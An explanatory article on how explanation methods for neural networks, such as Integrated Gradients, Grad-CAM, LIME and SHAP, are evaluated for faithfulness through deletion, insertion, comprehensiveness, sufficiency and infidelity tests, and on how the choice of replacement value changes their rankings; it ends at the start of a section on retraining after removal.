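# How explanation methods for neural networks are tested against one another

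## What explanation methods produce and what it takes to compare them

An explanation method is a procedure that takes a trained machine-learning model, and usually one input, and returns an account of why the model behaved as it did. These methods exist mainly because of neural networks, which compute their outputs from large sets of numbers, called parameters, that are adjusted during training. An engineer can print out every parameter of a network and still not know why it classified a harmless mole as cancer. Research on this problem, known as explainable AI or interpretability, has produced dozens of methods over the last decade. They often give different explanations of the same output, so anyone who wants to rely on one has to choose among them. A second line of research therefore studies how to test them.

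### The main families of method

The most familiar kind of explanation is an attribution, which gives each input feature (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) a number for its importance to one output. For images, people usually draw these numbers as a heatmap over the picture, called a saliency map. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 70.6% of whom had used attribution in a recent project. Together they named 16 attribution techniques.

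Many of these techniques start from the gradient, $\partial f/\partial x_i$, which measures how fast the model's output $f$ changes as feature $x_i$ changes slightly. The plain gradient method uses the gradient as the attribution, and input times gradient multiplies it by the feature's value. Both methods fail where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) showed this in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* with the single-input network $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$. Its output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays there. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so both methods give the feature an attribution of zero, even though moving it from 0 to 2 raised the output.

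Their own method, Integrated Gradients, avoids this by adding up gradients along a path. The path starts at a replacement value $x'$, which stands for the absence of the feature (a black image, for instance; the literature calls it a baseline), and runs in a straight line to the actual input. Let $p(t) = (1-t)\,x' + t\,x$ be the point a fraction $t$ of the way along, and let $g_i$ be the gradient for feature $i$. That feature then receives

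$$IG_i = \Big(\int_0^1 g_i\big(p(t)\big)\,dt\Big)\cdot(x_i - x'_i)$$

The attributions then sum exactly to $f(x) - f(x')$. In the example above, with $x'=0$, the single feature receives the full attribution of 1. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Grad-CAM*, uses gradients deeper inside the network. It applies to convolutional networks, image models built from layers of small pattern detectors. The last such layer holds a stack of coarse grids $A^k$, each recording where in the image one learned pattern turned up. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the score for a class $c$ with respect to every cell of a grid, averages these into one weight $\alpha_k^c$, adds the grids together in proportion to their weights, and sets negative totals to zero:

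$$L^c = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The resulting map is blurry. For VGG, a widely used image network, it is a 14 by 14 grid, which the software stretches to the size of the picture.

A second family, perturbation methods, changes the input and measures how the output changes, without needing gradients or other access to the model's internals. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the class score falls. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) multiplies the image by many random masks and scores each pixel by the model's average output over the masks that left it visible. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which divides the image into patches of similar pixels, greys out random subsets of them, and fits a simple linear model to the outputs, counting variants close to the original more heavily. The explanation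 consists of the few patches with the largest weights in that linear model.

Kernel SHAP also fits a linear model to partly masked inputs. It weights the samples so that the model's coefficients equal Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for dividing a payoff among players (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*). A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature is added to the ones before it, taken over every order in which the features could be added. Since $d$ features have $2^d$ subsets, in practice the method estimates the values from a small sample of subsets.

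Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, defines a counterfactual explanation as the smallest change to the feature values that would produce a different, typically more favourable, prediction. A rejected loan applicant might learn that the model would have approved the same application with a slightly higher income. Several different changes would often work, and Stefanowski notes that even very similar methods can return quite different counterfactuals.

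Other methods explain an output by what happened inside the network. They search for patterns of internal activity that match a concept, such as stripes, and identify which ones contributed to the output. One tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a few active features. Moshkovitz and colleagues reviewed 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They classed 31% as work on concept-based explanations, including sparse autoencoders, and 18% as work on attribution. Researchers and the practitioners in the survey seem to focus on rather different methods.

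Finally, an explanation can consist of ordinary sentences. A developer can train an extra component to write a reason for each output, or a language model can write out its reasoning before answering. These explanations are the easiest to read, but neither method guarantees that they describe the computation that produced the output.

### Two heatmaps of one picture

Selvaraju and colleagues illustrated their method, Grad-CAM, with a photograph of a cat and a dog. They produced heatmaps for two of the labels an image network can give, "tiger cat" and "boxer". For "tiger cat", Grad-CAM marks the cat and not the dog, and for "boxer" it does the reverse. They also tried guided backpropagation, a variant of the plain gradient that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network. Its maps show fine detail in both animals and look nearly the same for both labels.

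Guided backpropagation's map hardly changes between "tiger cat" and "boxer", so it cannot explain why the network scored the cat and the dog differently. That is a reason to doubt guided backpropagation, but it doesn't show that the network relied on the region Grad-CAM marked. Grad-CAM's map looks right because it falls where a person would look, and the network may use different evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car on a road. If the network partly recognises cars by the road under them, a correct heatmap highlights the road, and anyone who judges it by the outline of the car will mark it down.

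*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri et al., 2026) considers two heatmaps for the same "bird" output, one that looks sensible and one that looks odd. The sensible-looking heatmap may come from a sound model and an accurate explanation, or from a flawed model and an explanation that misses the flaw. The odd-looking one may come from a flawed model and an accurate explanation, or from a sound model and a bad explanation. Judging the heatmaps by appearance leads to the right conclusion in only one of these four cases.

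Nobody knows the true reason for the network's output, which would settle which explanation is correct. Researchers can inspect every multiplication the network performed, but to check a heatmap they would need a correct summary of that computation in terms of ears, roads and backgrounds, which is what the explanation method was supposed to provide.

Two methods can also disagree without either having made a mistake. Take a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with the input $(1, 3)$ and zero as the replacement value for both. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller number at every point along the path. Shapley values split the credit equally, because neither number raises the output until the other is present. Sundararajan and colleagues, who advocate a method of their own, concede that preferring one answer to the other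 "seems somewhat subjective". Sarpong and Commey go further and argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions, so asking which of two attributions is correct often amounts to asking which assumptions one prefers. That is true of cases like this one, but it does not justify a heatmap that highlights a region the network ignored.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) build on earlier work by Herman and by Wiegreffe and Pinter to distinguish two virtues that are easy to confuse, though an explanation can have either without the other. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, while plausibility is how convincing it is to people.

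Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier that shows how a convincing explanation can differ from a true one. They trained it to distinguish wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like. It would therefore label a husky standing in snow a wolf. A heatmap highlighting that dog's muzzle and ears would be convincing, because a person would look there to tell the animals apart, but it would be false. A heatmap highlighting the snow would be true, though it would look like a malfunction. The wrong label might at least make a viewer suspicious of the first heatmap, but if the animal were a wolf in snow, the label would be right and a heatmap highlighting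 its face would raise no suspicion.

Ribeiro and colleagues showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Before seeing any explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow or background as a possible influence on its predictions. After seeing LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. So a faithful explanation can correct a mistaken belief about a model, at least among students who already know what a spurious correlation is. The students never saw a false heatmap highlighting the dog, so we don't know whether one would have misled them.

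Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness. People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model that well they would not need the explanation. Human annotations do not solve the problem either, since they record what the model should have used. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how the model reached it. They also warn against demanding perfect faithfulness, because any explanation loses something by simplifying the model, and somebody will always find an input on which it fails. They prefer a graded measure that can show whether a method is faithful enough for a particular use.

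An explanation's usefulness is also separate from its correctness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains a model's answers by highlighting words in a text. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the better-looking explanations and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that an explanation can also be correct but too coarse to offer any insight.

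### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) introduced the standard classification of tests, which runs from the most realistic, which require the most resources, to those that require the fewest.

Doshi-Velez and Kim put application-grounded evaluation at the top, where experts perform real tasks. If a method is supposed to help doctors diagnose patients, the experimenter has doctors diagnose patients with it and counts the errors. They add that the method's explanations should be compared with explanations written by people.

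Human-grounded evaluation uses simplified tasks, usually with lay people, who cost less and are easier to recruit. Participants might see two explanations and pick the better one, which measures plausibility. They might see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, which is called forward simulation. Or they might say what change to the input would change the output.

Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no human participants and instead computes a score that stands in for quality, such as how few features an explanation uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought such tests most appropriate once experiments with people had shown that the score tracks something people need, but they also allowed them for immature methods and when human experiments would be unethical. They considered it an open problem which scores predict success in which real tasks.

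Researchers have mostly used formal tests rather than user studies. Among the 617 papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed, 56% claimed to test faithfulness and 11% included a user study. A language model read the papers and agreed with human readers on 88% of a sample of 25 answers, so the percentages are approximate, but the gap is far too wide for that to matter. The 617 papers also exclude those from conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. An earlier review, *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta and colleagues, 2022), covered 312 papers that introduced an explanation method between 2014 and 2020. A third of them offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few hand-picked examples.

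Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report a much lower figure in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They found studies with people in 128 of 18,254 papers, or 0.7%. They searched only titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation", so they would have missed papers that mentioned a study only in the main text, and the true share is surely higher. Of the 128 papers, thirteen did not report how many people took part, and many simply asked participants whether they found the explanation explainable, yes or no.

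The shortage of user studies matters most for claims that a method helps people understand a model. Suh and colleagues compare an explanation to a signal, and nobody can tell whether a signal got through without checking at the receiving end. More user studies would not help much with claims of faithfulness, and Nauta and colleagues collect the arguments for this view. Participants favour simple explanations that match what they expected, so user studies can penalise a method for accurately reporting a strange model. Small changes of settings can also generate thousands of different explanations, far more than people could rate.

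The true reason for a model's prediction is unknown, so formal tests of faithfulness rely on assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg identify three behind the tests then in use. The first is that two models which always make the same predictions must reason in the same way, so a faithful method should explain them identically. The second is that a model reasons similarly about similar inputs when it gives similar outputs, so the explanations should also be similar. Both are open to doubt, since two networks can reach the same answers in different ways. The third is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. If that holds, a computer can test a heatmap by erasing the parts it marks as important, which should change the output.

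## Measuring faithfulness by removing parts of the input

The most common formal test of faithfulness removes the features that an explanation marks as important. Dembinsky and colleagues found versions of it in 75 of the 362 sources they reviewed. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* lists 31 papers that removed or added features one by one, more than for any other test of correctness. The test works on any model that returns a score. Its versions differ in what they remove and what they count as success, and those differences can reverse the result.

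### Deletion and insertion curves

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, developed the test for heatmaps of colour photographs. They divided each photograph into squares of 9 by 9 pixels, ranked the squares by their heatmap values, and overwrote them with random colours, starting with the most relevant. After each square they recorded the model's score $f$ for the class it had originally predicted. With $x^{(k)}$ for the image after $k$ squares have gone, the result for one image is the average fall in the score over $L$ steps:

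$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\Big(f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)})\Big)$$

AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve". A good heatmap gives the highest ranks to the squares that most affect the model's score, so removing squares in ranked order makes the score drop sharply early on and the area is large. Samek and colleagues removed 100 squares, or 15.7% of each image, and averaged the results over 5,040 photographs from each of three collections.

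Samek and colleagues also removed squares in random order as a control, because overwriting a sixth of any photograph does some damage. Heatmaps made from the gradient did worse than this control on one collection, SUN397. The network had been trained on a different collection, and they suggest that gradients mean little on photographs unlike the training data. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) gave the best results on all three collections. It passes the output score back through the network, dividing it at each layer in proportion to each neuron's contribution. Samek and colleagues had developed LRP themselves, though they point out that the test does not depend on how LRP divides the score. The methods' lead over random order was much smaller on cluttered scenes, where almost every part of the picture holds some evidence. An AOPC value therefore depends on the images and the network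 as well as the method, so it is mainly useful for comparing methods on the same images and network.

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the two versions that most researchers now use for images. Their deletion test has four steps:

1. Run the model on the intact image and record the probability of the predicted class.
2. Set the pixels with the highest heatmap values to black and record the probability again.
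3. Repeat with the next batch of pixels until the whole image is black.
4. Plot the probabilities against the fraction of pixels removed and calculate the area under the curve.

In the deletion test, a small area under the probability curve is good because it means the probability fell quickly. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in the same order, most important first, so a large area is good. Deletion tests whether the model needs the marked pixels to keep its output, while insertion tests whether those pixels are enough to bring the output back.

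The insertion and deletion tests hide pixels differently. In the insertion test, restoring an oval region on a plain background can make a network classify the image as a balloon. A blurred background makes this kind of error less likely because it has no sharp edges. Blurring works badly for deletion because a good network can often infer what a small blurred patch contains from its surroundings. The choice of replacement value can also change which explanation method scores best.

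Petsiuk and colleagues compared four methods on ResNet50, a standard image network. Their own method, RISE, had the smallest deletion area (0.108), followed by LIME (0.122), Grad-CAM (0.123) and occlusion (0.142). The insertion test gave the same order, with areas from 0.727 for RISE down to 0.662 for occlusion, and both tests gave that order again on a second network. This agreement is some evidence that the ranking isn't an artifact of a single test. However, RISE has an advantage because its random masking is similar to what the deletion test does.

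Some methods now optimise the score directly. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) optimises the areas under the insertion and deletion curves and measures faithfulness as the insertion area minus the deletion area. A high score then shows that the optimisation worked, and a reader needs other evidence to conclude that the explanation is faithful. The paper checks its best methods on a separate measure, the smallest change to the input that alters the predicted class.

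Comparing explanation methods with random attributions is still useful for exposing failures, but a failure can be hard to interpret. In *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025), two established methods, SHAP and MAPLE, had lower average insertion scores than random attributions. They may have ranked the features badly, or the scores may be misleading, because the test replaced missing features with random numbers and the model may respond differently to such inputs than to real ones.

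### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

For text, the standard pair of tests comes from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support the right answer. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that the model gives its predicted class for the text $x$, and let $r$ be the words that the explanation selects. The model then runs on the text without those words, written $x \setminus r$, and on those words alone:

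$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

Comprehensiveness tests whether the prediction depends on the selected words. A high value is good because it means the model's confidence fell when those words were removed. A negative value means its confidence rose. Sufficiency tests whether the selected words support the prediction by themselves. Despite the name, a low value is good, because it means that removing the rest of the text lowered the model's confidence only a little.

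Both formulas need a set of selected words, but an attribution gives every word a number. DeYoung and colleagues therefore select the top-ranked words, taking either as many as people marked on average in that dataset, or the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% in turn and averaging the results. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses the same approach on language models, with the top 10% to 50%. The selection has to be limited in length because an explanation that selected the whole text would have a perfect sufficiency of zero and would explain nothing. This is one reason why *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes such tests as measuring a blend of correctness, compactness and completeness.

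On film reviews, the words that LIME ranked highest had a comprehensiveness of 0.187 and a sufficiency of 0.093, against 0.058 and 0.330 for random words. LIME did well on both tests across most of the datasets. Words can also be ranked by the gradient or by attention weights, which are numbers the network computes to weight each word. The gradient had better comprehensiveness than attention on all seven datasets, but worse sufficiency on five. The differences in sufficiency on those five were small, between 0.009 and 0.015, so they could be noise. DeYoung and colleagues offered the tests as a starting point and said that how to measure faithfulness was an open question.

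### Faithfulness correlation and infidelity

Deletion, insertion, comprehensiveness and sufficiency use only the order in which an attribution ranks the features. If one feature has an attribution of 10 and the next has 1, the result is the same as if the next had 9. Two other tests use the attribution values themselves.

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, start from the idea that removing a group of features should lower the output in proportion to the sum of their attributions. They fix a group size, draw random groups $S$ of that size, and set the features in each group to a replacement value, which gives the altered input $x^{\setminus S}$. With $\phi_i$ for the attribution of feature $i$, the faithfulness correlation is

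$$\mu_F = \underset{S}{\text{corr}}\Big(\sum_{i \in S}\phi_i,\; f(x) - f(x^{\setminus S})\Big)$$

A value of 1 means that the drop in output increases linearly with the summed attributions. Doubling every attribution leaves the correlation unchanged, so the test measures only the relative sizes of the effects. Most inputs have too many possible groups to try them all, and Bhatt and colleagues warn that a random sample of groups may give an inaccurate estimate.

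Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, had already proposed a stricter test that replaces the correlation with a squared error. Let $I$ be a random change to the input, with one number for each feature. The infidelity of an attribution $\phi$ is

$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top\phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

The term $I^\top\phi$ multiplies each feature's change by its attribution and adds up the results. That sum is the fall in output that the attribution predicts when the input changes, and the other term is the actual fall. Infidelity is the average squared gap between them, so a perfect score is zero.

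The experimenter chooses which changes to try, and Yeh and colleagues proved that this choice can determine which method scores best. If $I$ changes one feature by a tiny amount, the gradient has the lowest possible infidelity. If $I$ removes one feature entirely, occlusion does. If $I$ removes groups of features with the probabilities used in the Shapley formula, Shapley values do. Each method therefore best describes how the model responds to a different kind of change. Sarpong and Commey describe a related problem with checking that attributions add up to the total change in output. Methods such as Integrated Gradients pass trivially because they guarantee this by design.

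Low infidelity also doesn't rule out other faults. Yeh and colleagues tested explanations of ImageNet photographs by removing square patches. Guided backpropagation had an infidelity of 0.15, compared with 0.24 for Integrated Gradients and 0.25 for the gradient, even though its maps look nearly the same for "tiger cat" and "boxer". An explanation they designed to minimise this version of infidelity reached 0.04.

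The test can be informative when the changes to the input match what somebody wants to know. In another experiment, Yeh and colleagues combined a picture of a bird or a frog with a written caption, and trained one network to rely on the picture and another to rely on the caption. They then asked 16 people to work out from explanations which half a network used. The change $I$ removed either the picture or the caption. People were right 88% of the time with the explanation that minimised infidelity, but only 47% to 53% of the time with the gradient, a smoothed gradient and Integrated Gradients, which is no better than guessing. The study was small, but the explanation that did best addressed the same question that the participants were asked.

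### A model on which the tests conflict

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can disagree even when there is no noise at all. Suppose a model scores how positive a film review is, using three words that are each present or absent: $a$ is "superb", $b$ is "wonderful" and $c$ is "truly". Either word of praise adds 0.4 to the score, but having both adds no more than having one. "Truly" adds another 0.4, provided there is some praise for it to strengthen. The score is

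$$0.1 + 0.4\,(a \text{ or } b) + 0.4\,c\,(a \text{ or } b)$$

so a review with all three words scores 0.9. Now compare an explanation that selects only $a$ with one that selects only $c$.

| Explanation | Score without the selected word | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Score with only the selected word | Sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| $c$ | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

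$c$ is the better explanation by comprehensiveness, but $a$ is better by sufficiency, because $a$ and $b$ are redundant. Deleting "superb" doesn't change the score when "wonderful" is still there, so $a$ appears not to matter. Yet "superb" alone produces more than half of the full score, whereas "truly" contributes nothing without a word of praise. Both results are correct, since the model does not need $a$ when $b$ is present, and $a$ alone contributes more than $c$ alone.

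The deletion and insertion curves conflict in the same way. Removing the words in the order $a, b, c$ gives a deletion area of 0.50, and the order $a, c, b$ gives 0.63. The insertion areas for these orders are also 0.50 and 0.63. A small area is better for deletion and a large area is better for insertion, so $a, b, c$ is better on deletion and $a, c, b$ is better on insertion. Subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area gives zero for all six possible orders, so the difference cannot rank them.

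Even a single test can give opposite results depending on how many words it removes at a time. Suppose an attribution gives $a$ and $b$ zero and $c$ 0.4, which are the falls in score when each word is removed alone. If the test removes one word at a time, this attribution has zero infidelity and a faithfulness correlation of 1. If it removes two, the correlation is −1, because the largest fall comes from removing $a$ and $b$ together, and that pair has the smallest total attribution.

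### What an explanation claims

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that such conflicts are to be expected. A faithful explanation must be accurate about the model, and only a definite claim can be accurate or inaccurate. A highlighted word is not a definite claim. It could mean that the prediction depends on the word, or that the word is enough to support the prediction. An attribution could be a forecast of how much the output will change, a ranking of features, or just a way of picking out the top few.

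A test of faithfulness therefore has to specify three things that the general requirement leaves open: a claim to check, a set of altered inputs to check it on, and a rule for combining the results, such as an average or a correlation. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight existing tests in these terms and sorted them into three groups. The eight tests include those described above and two "prediction gap" tests, which add random noise to some of the features and measure how far the output moves in either direction.

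| Group | What the explanation is taken to claim | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | The attribution values predict or track changes in the score | Infidelity, faithfulness correlation |
| Dependence | Disturbing the identified features moves the score | Comprehensiveness, AOPC, prediction gap on important features |
| Retained support and invariance | The identified features support a high score alone, or disturbing the others changes little | Sufficiency, insertion, prediction gap on unimportant features |

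They also constructed a four-feature model and three attributions of the same output, then tested the attributions with infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Each attribution ranked first on a different test. Adding a feature never lowers the model's score, so the tests can disagree even when no feature counts against the prediction.

On this view, conflicting tests can each be legitimate, and the right response is to ask which claim matters for the intended use. Shanklin and colleagues contrast this view with two rivals. One is that the tests measure different concepts that share a name, as often happens with fairness and privacy. For example, two people might disagree about what faithfulness is, one holding that a faithful explanation must match the network's internal computation and the other only that removing the marked features must lower the score. Shanklin and colleagues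 reply that all eight tests share one standard, since each relies on the model's scores at the original input and at altered versions of it.

The reply is only partly convincing, because their framework admits only tests of that kind and excludes, for instance, tests that retrain the model. Two networks that gave identical outputs for every input would get identical results on all eight tests, even if they computed those outputs differently. That difference matters under Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness, and altering inputs cannot reveal it. The argument is better at explaining why these eight tests conflict than at explaining faithfulness in general, and Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to attributions and selected features.

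The other rival view, that the tests are noisy measurements of one quantity, can explain only some of the disagreement between them. On this view, better sampling and better replacement values should bring the tests together. Noise surely does cause some of the disagreement in practice, and Shanklin and colleagues allow that the replacement value may count as a source of error in one setting and as part of the claim in another. But noise cannot explain the film review example, where every score is exact, because comprehensiveness and sufficiency are different quantities and measuring both perfectly would not make them agree.

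If all this is right, a claim that one method is more faithful than another is incomplete on its own. A developer could also abuse such claims by running several tests and reporting only the most flattering result. Shanklin and colleagues propose that evaluators state their choices and justify them by the form of the explanation, the rules that govern it and the purpose it serves.

### Reasons for refusing credit

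They test this on a case where the law requires faithful explanations. A US lender that refuses someone credit must send a notice giving the principal reasons. The official interpretation of Regulation B, the rule behind these notices, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The notices are mainly meant to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain themselves, and to help applicants correct errors or improve their next application.

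Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to choose the reasons given in a credit notice when a machine-learning model makes the decision, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. The procedure groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with a reference profile that the model would approve. It uses Shapley values to divide the difference between their scores among the factors, and the notice lists the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues proved that, for a notice of fixed length, the procedure chooses the reasons that score best on a version of faithfulness correlation. It therefore has a particular claim and set of comparisons built into it, which may or may not suit a credit notice.

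The setting fairly clearly favours a reference profile near the borderline for approval. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, and one of the regulation's example methods compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. An applicant who wants to qualify next time also needs to know where they fell short of that standard. The bank's researchers allow for such a profile, but their illustration uses a much stronger applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile on every measure.

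The setting is less helpful when factors act together. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant with a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit, which add 4 points to the risk score only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5, each independently. Shapley values give the credit history and the credit use 2 points each, so a notice with two reasons would list the missed payments and the enquiries. Correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If the figure for credit use were a clerical error, the applicant would have no reason to check it based on the notice.

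As with the film review, comprehensiveness and sufficiency give different rankings for this applicant. Replacing the two factors the bank named with reference values lowers the score by 5.5 points, while replacing the missed payments and the credit history lowers it by 7, so the latter pair is better on comprehensiveness. When only the bank's two factors are kept, they account for 5.5 of the total 9.5 points, more than any other pair, so they are best on sufficiency.

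Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone can also fail. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so the notice would omit both. Regulation B requires lenders to give the principal reasons but lets them choose how to select those reasons.

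## How the choice of replacement value changes the ranking

Every test that removes features requires the experimenter to choose a replacement value, much like the reference profile in the Wells Fargo procedure. A neural network takes a fixed number of inputs, so the experimenter cannot remove a pixel without putting something in its place.

A good replacement value removes the information that the pixel carried and keeps the input in distribution, which means similar to the training data. The model's output on an out-of-distribution input may mean little. If a photograph with many pixels replaced by black gets a low score for "dog", the replacement may have removed the evidence for a dog, or it may have disrupted the network in some other way.

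These two aims conflict, because a patch that blends into a photograph usually resembles what it replaced. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues describe the problem for three common choices in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022). The dataset's average colour hardly changes a pixel that was already close to it. Random noise destroys more information, but it adds a fine grain that photographs do not have. Blurring avoids the grain but can leave some information in place. As a precaution, they replace at most 15% of the pixels, about as many as Samek and colleagues did. This keeps the images closer to real ones but leaves most of each ranking untested.

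### A linear example

The replacement value matters even for a model that behaves predictably on every input. Take the score $f(x) = x_1 + 3x_2$ and the input $(10, 2)$, which scores 16. If $w_i$ is the weight of feature $i$ and $r_i$ is its replacement value, replacing the feature lowers the score by

$$w_i\,(x_i - r_i)$$

Replacing $x_1$ with zero lowers the score by 10, and replacing $x_2$ with zero lowers it by 6, so $x_1$ matters more. Suppose the dataset means are 9 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. Replacing $x_1$ with its mean lowers the score by only 1, while replacing $x_2$ with its mean still lowers it by 6, so $x_2$ matters more. Both calculations are correct. $x_1$ contributes a lot compared with zero but little compared with its typical value, because $x_1$ is nearly always large.

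The replacement value also determines which explanation method ranks higher. Input times gradient assigns 10 to $x_1$ and 6 to $x_2$, so a deletion test removes $x_1$ first. The plain gradient assigns them 1 and 3, so the test removes $x_2$ first. When zeros replace the removed features, the score goes from 16 to 6 to 0 for input times gradient and from 16 to 10 to 0 for the plain gradient. Input times gradient ranks higher because its score falls faster. When the means replace them, the score goes from 16 to 15 to 9 for input times gradient and from 16 to 10 to 9 for the plain gradient, so the plain gradient ranks higher.

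Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) extended this point to all linear models in *Back to the Baseline*. They proved that when features are replaced with zero, ranking them by $w_i x_i$ gives the smallest possible deletion area. Input times gradient, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE all produce this ranking for a linear model. If the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a feature, the expected change in the score depends only on the feature's weight. They concluded that the best methods on this test are the gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the input.

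The second proof contains a sign error. Adding positive noise to a feature with a positive weight raises the score, so the gradient's order gives the smallest deletion area only if the test subtracts the noise. In the example, adding 0.5 to $x_2$ raises the score from 16 to 17.5, while subtracting 0.5 lowers it to 14.5. The broader conclusion still holds, since the best order depends on $w_i x_i$ in one test and on $w_i$ alone in the other.

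### Rankings on ImageNet

Picard and colleagues then tested more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet50 network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used more than 2,000 images and 11 replacement values, including black, average colours, random noise, shuffled pixels and scrambled frequencies. The methods' ranking on the deletion test changed greatly with the replacement value, so a developer could also get a flattering result by choosing which value to use.

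The insertion test, which restores pixels to an image made entirely of replacement values, gave much steadier rankings. This is surprising because in the linear case insertion depends on the replacement value just as deletion does. To find out why, Picard and colleagues measured how far each altered image was from the nearest training image, comparing the network's internal activity rather than the pixels. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from images far out of distribution, whereas most of the deletion score came from images still close to real ones.

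Their explanation is that insertion begins with an image in which the network can recognise nothing, so methods score well if their first few pixels quickly produce something recognisable. The same methods may do this well whatever the background, which would make the ranking steady without making it a good measure of faithfulness. The insertion ranking changed more with the replacement value on a vision transformer, a different kind of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The deletion ranking was as unreliable there as before.

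Blücher and colleagues proposed combining the deletion and insertion tests by subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area, which gave more consistent rankings in their experiments. Picard and colleagues tried this with 12 methods and 10 replacement values and found that the rankings still changed with the replacement value. They suspect that the earlier experiments used only mild replacement values, which keep images realistic but remove little information.

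None of the existing replacement values tested removed information well while keeping images in distribution. Those that lowered the network's class scores the most also moved the images furthest from the training data. The network assigned some classes high confidence when an image consisted only of the replacement value, so a grey rectangle that looks empty to a person may still raise the network's score for some class.

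### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed training a new network on the altered images, a procedure called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They computed an attribution for every image in the training and test sets and replaced the highest-ranked pixels with the dataset mean. They then trained a network with the same architecture from scratch on the altered training images and measured its accuracy on the altered test images. If the attribution had found the important pixels, the new network should have low accuracy. The grey replacement pixels should no longer cause errors by being unfamiliar, because they were present throughout training.

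Hooker and colleagues tested the effect of retraining by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet images. The original network's accuracy on the test images fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered images therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

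They also built a dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative, and tried a ranking that put those four last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the uninformative features, which made the worst possible ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy fell only after they had removed 75% of the features and began removing the informative ones.

In the main experiment, Hooker and colleagues tested 18 sets of attributions on three collections of photographs and trained five networks for each condition. They included two controls that do not depend on the network: a random ranking and a Sobel filter, which marks edges. The table gives results for ImageNet with 90% of the pixels removed.

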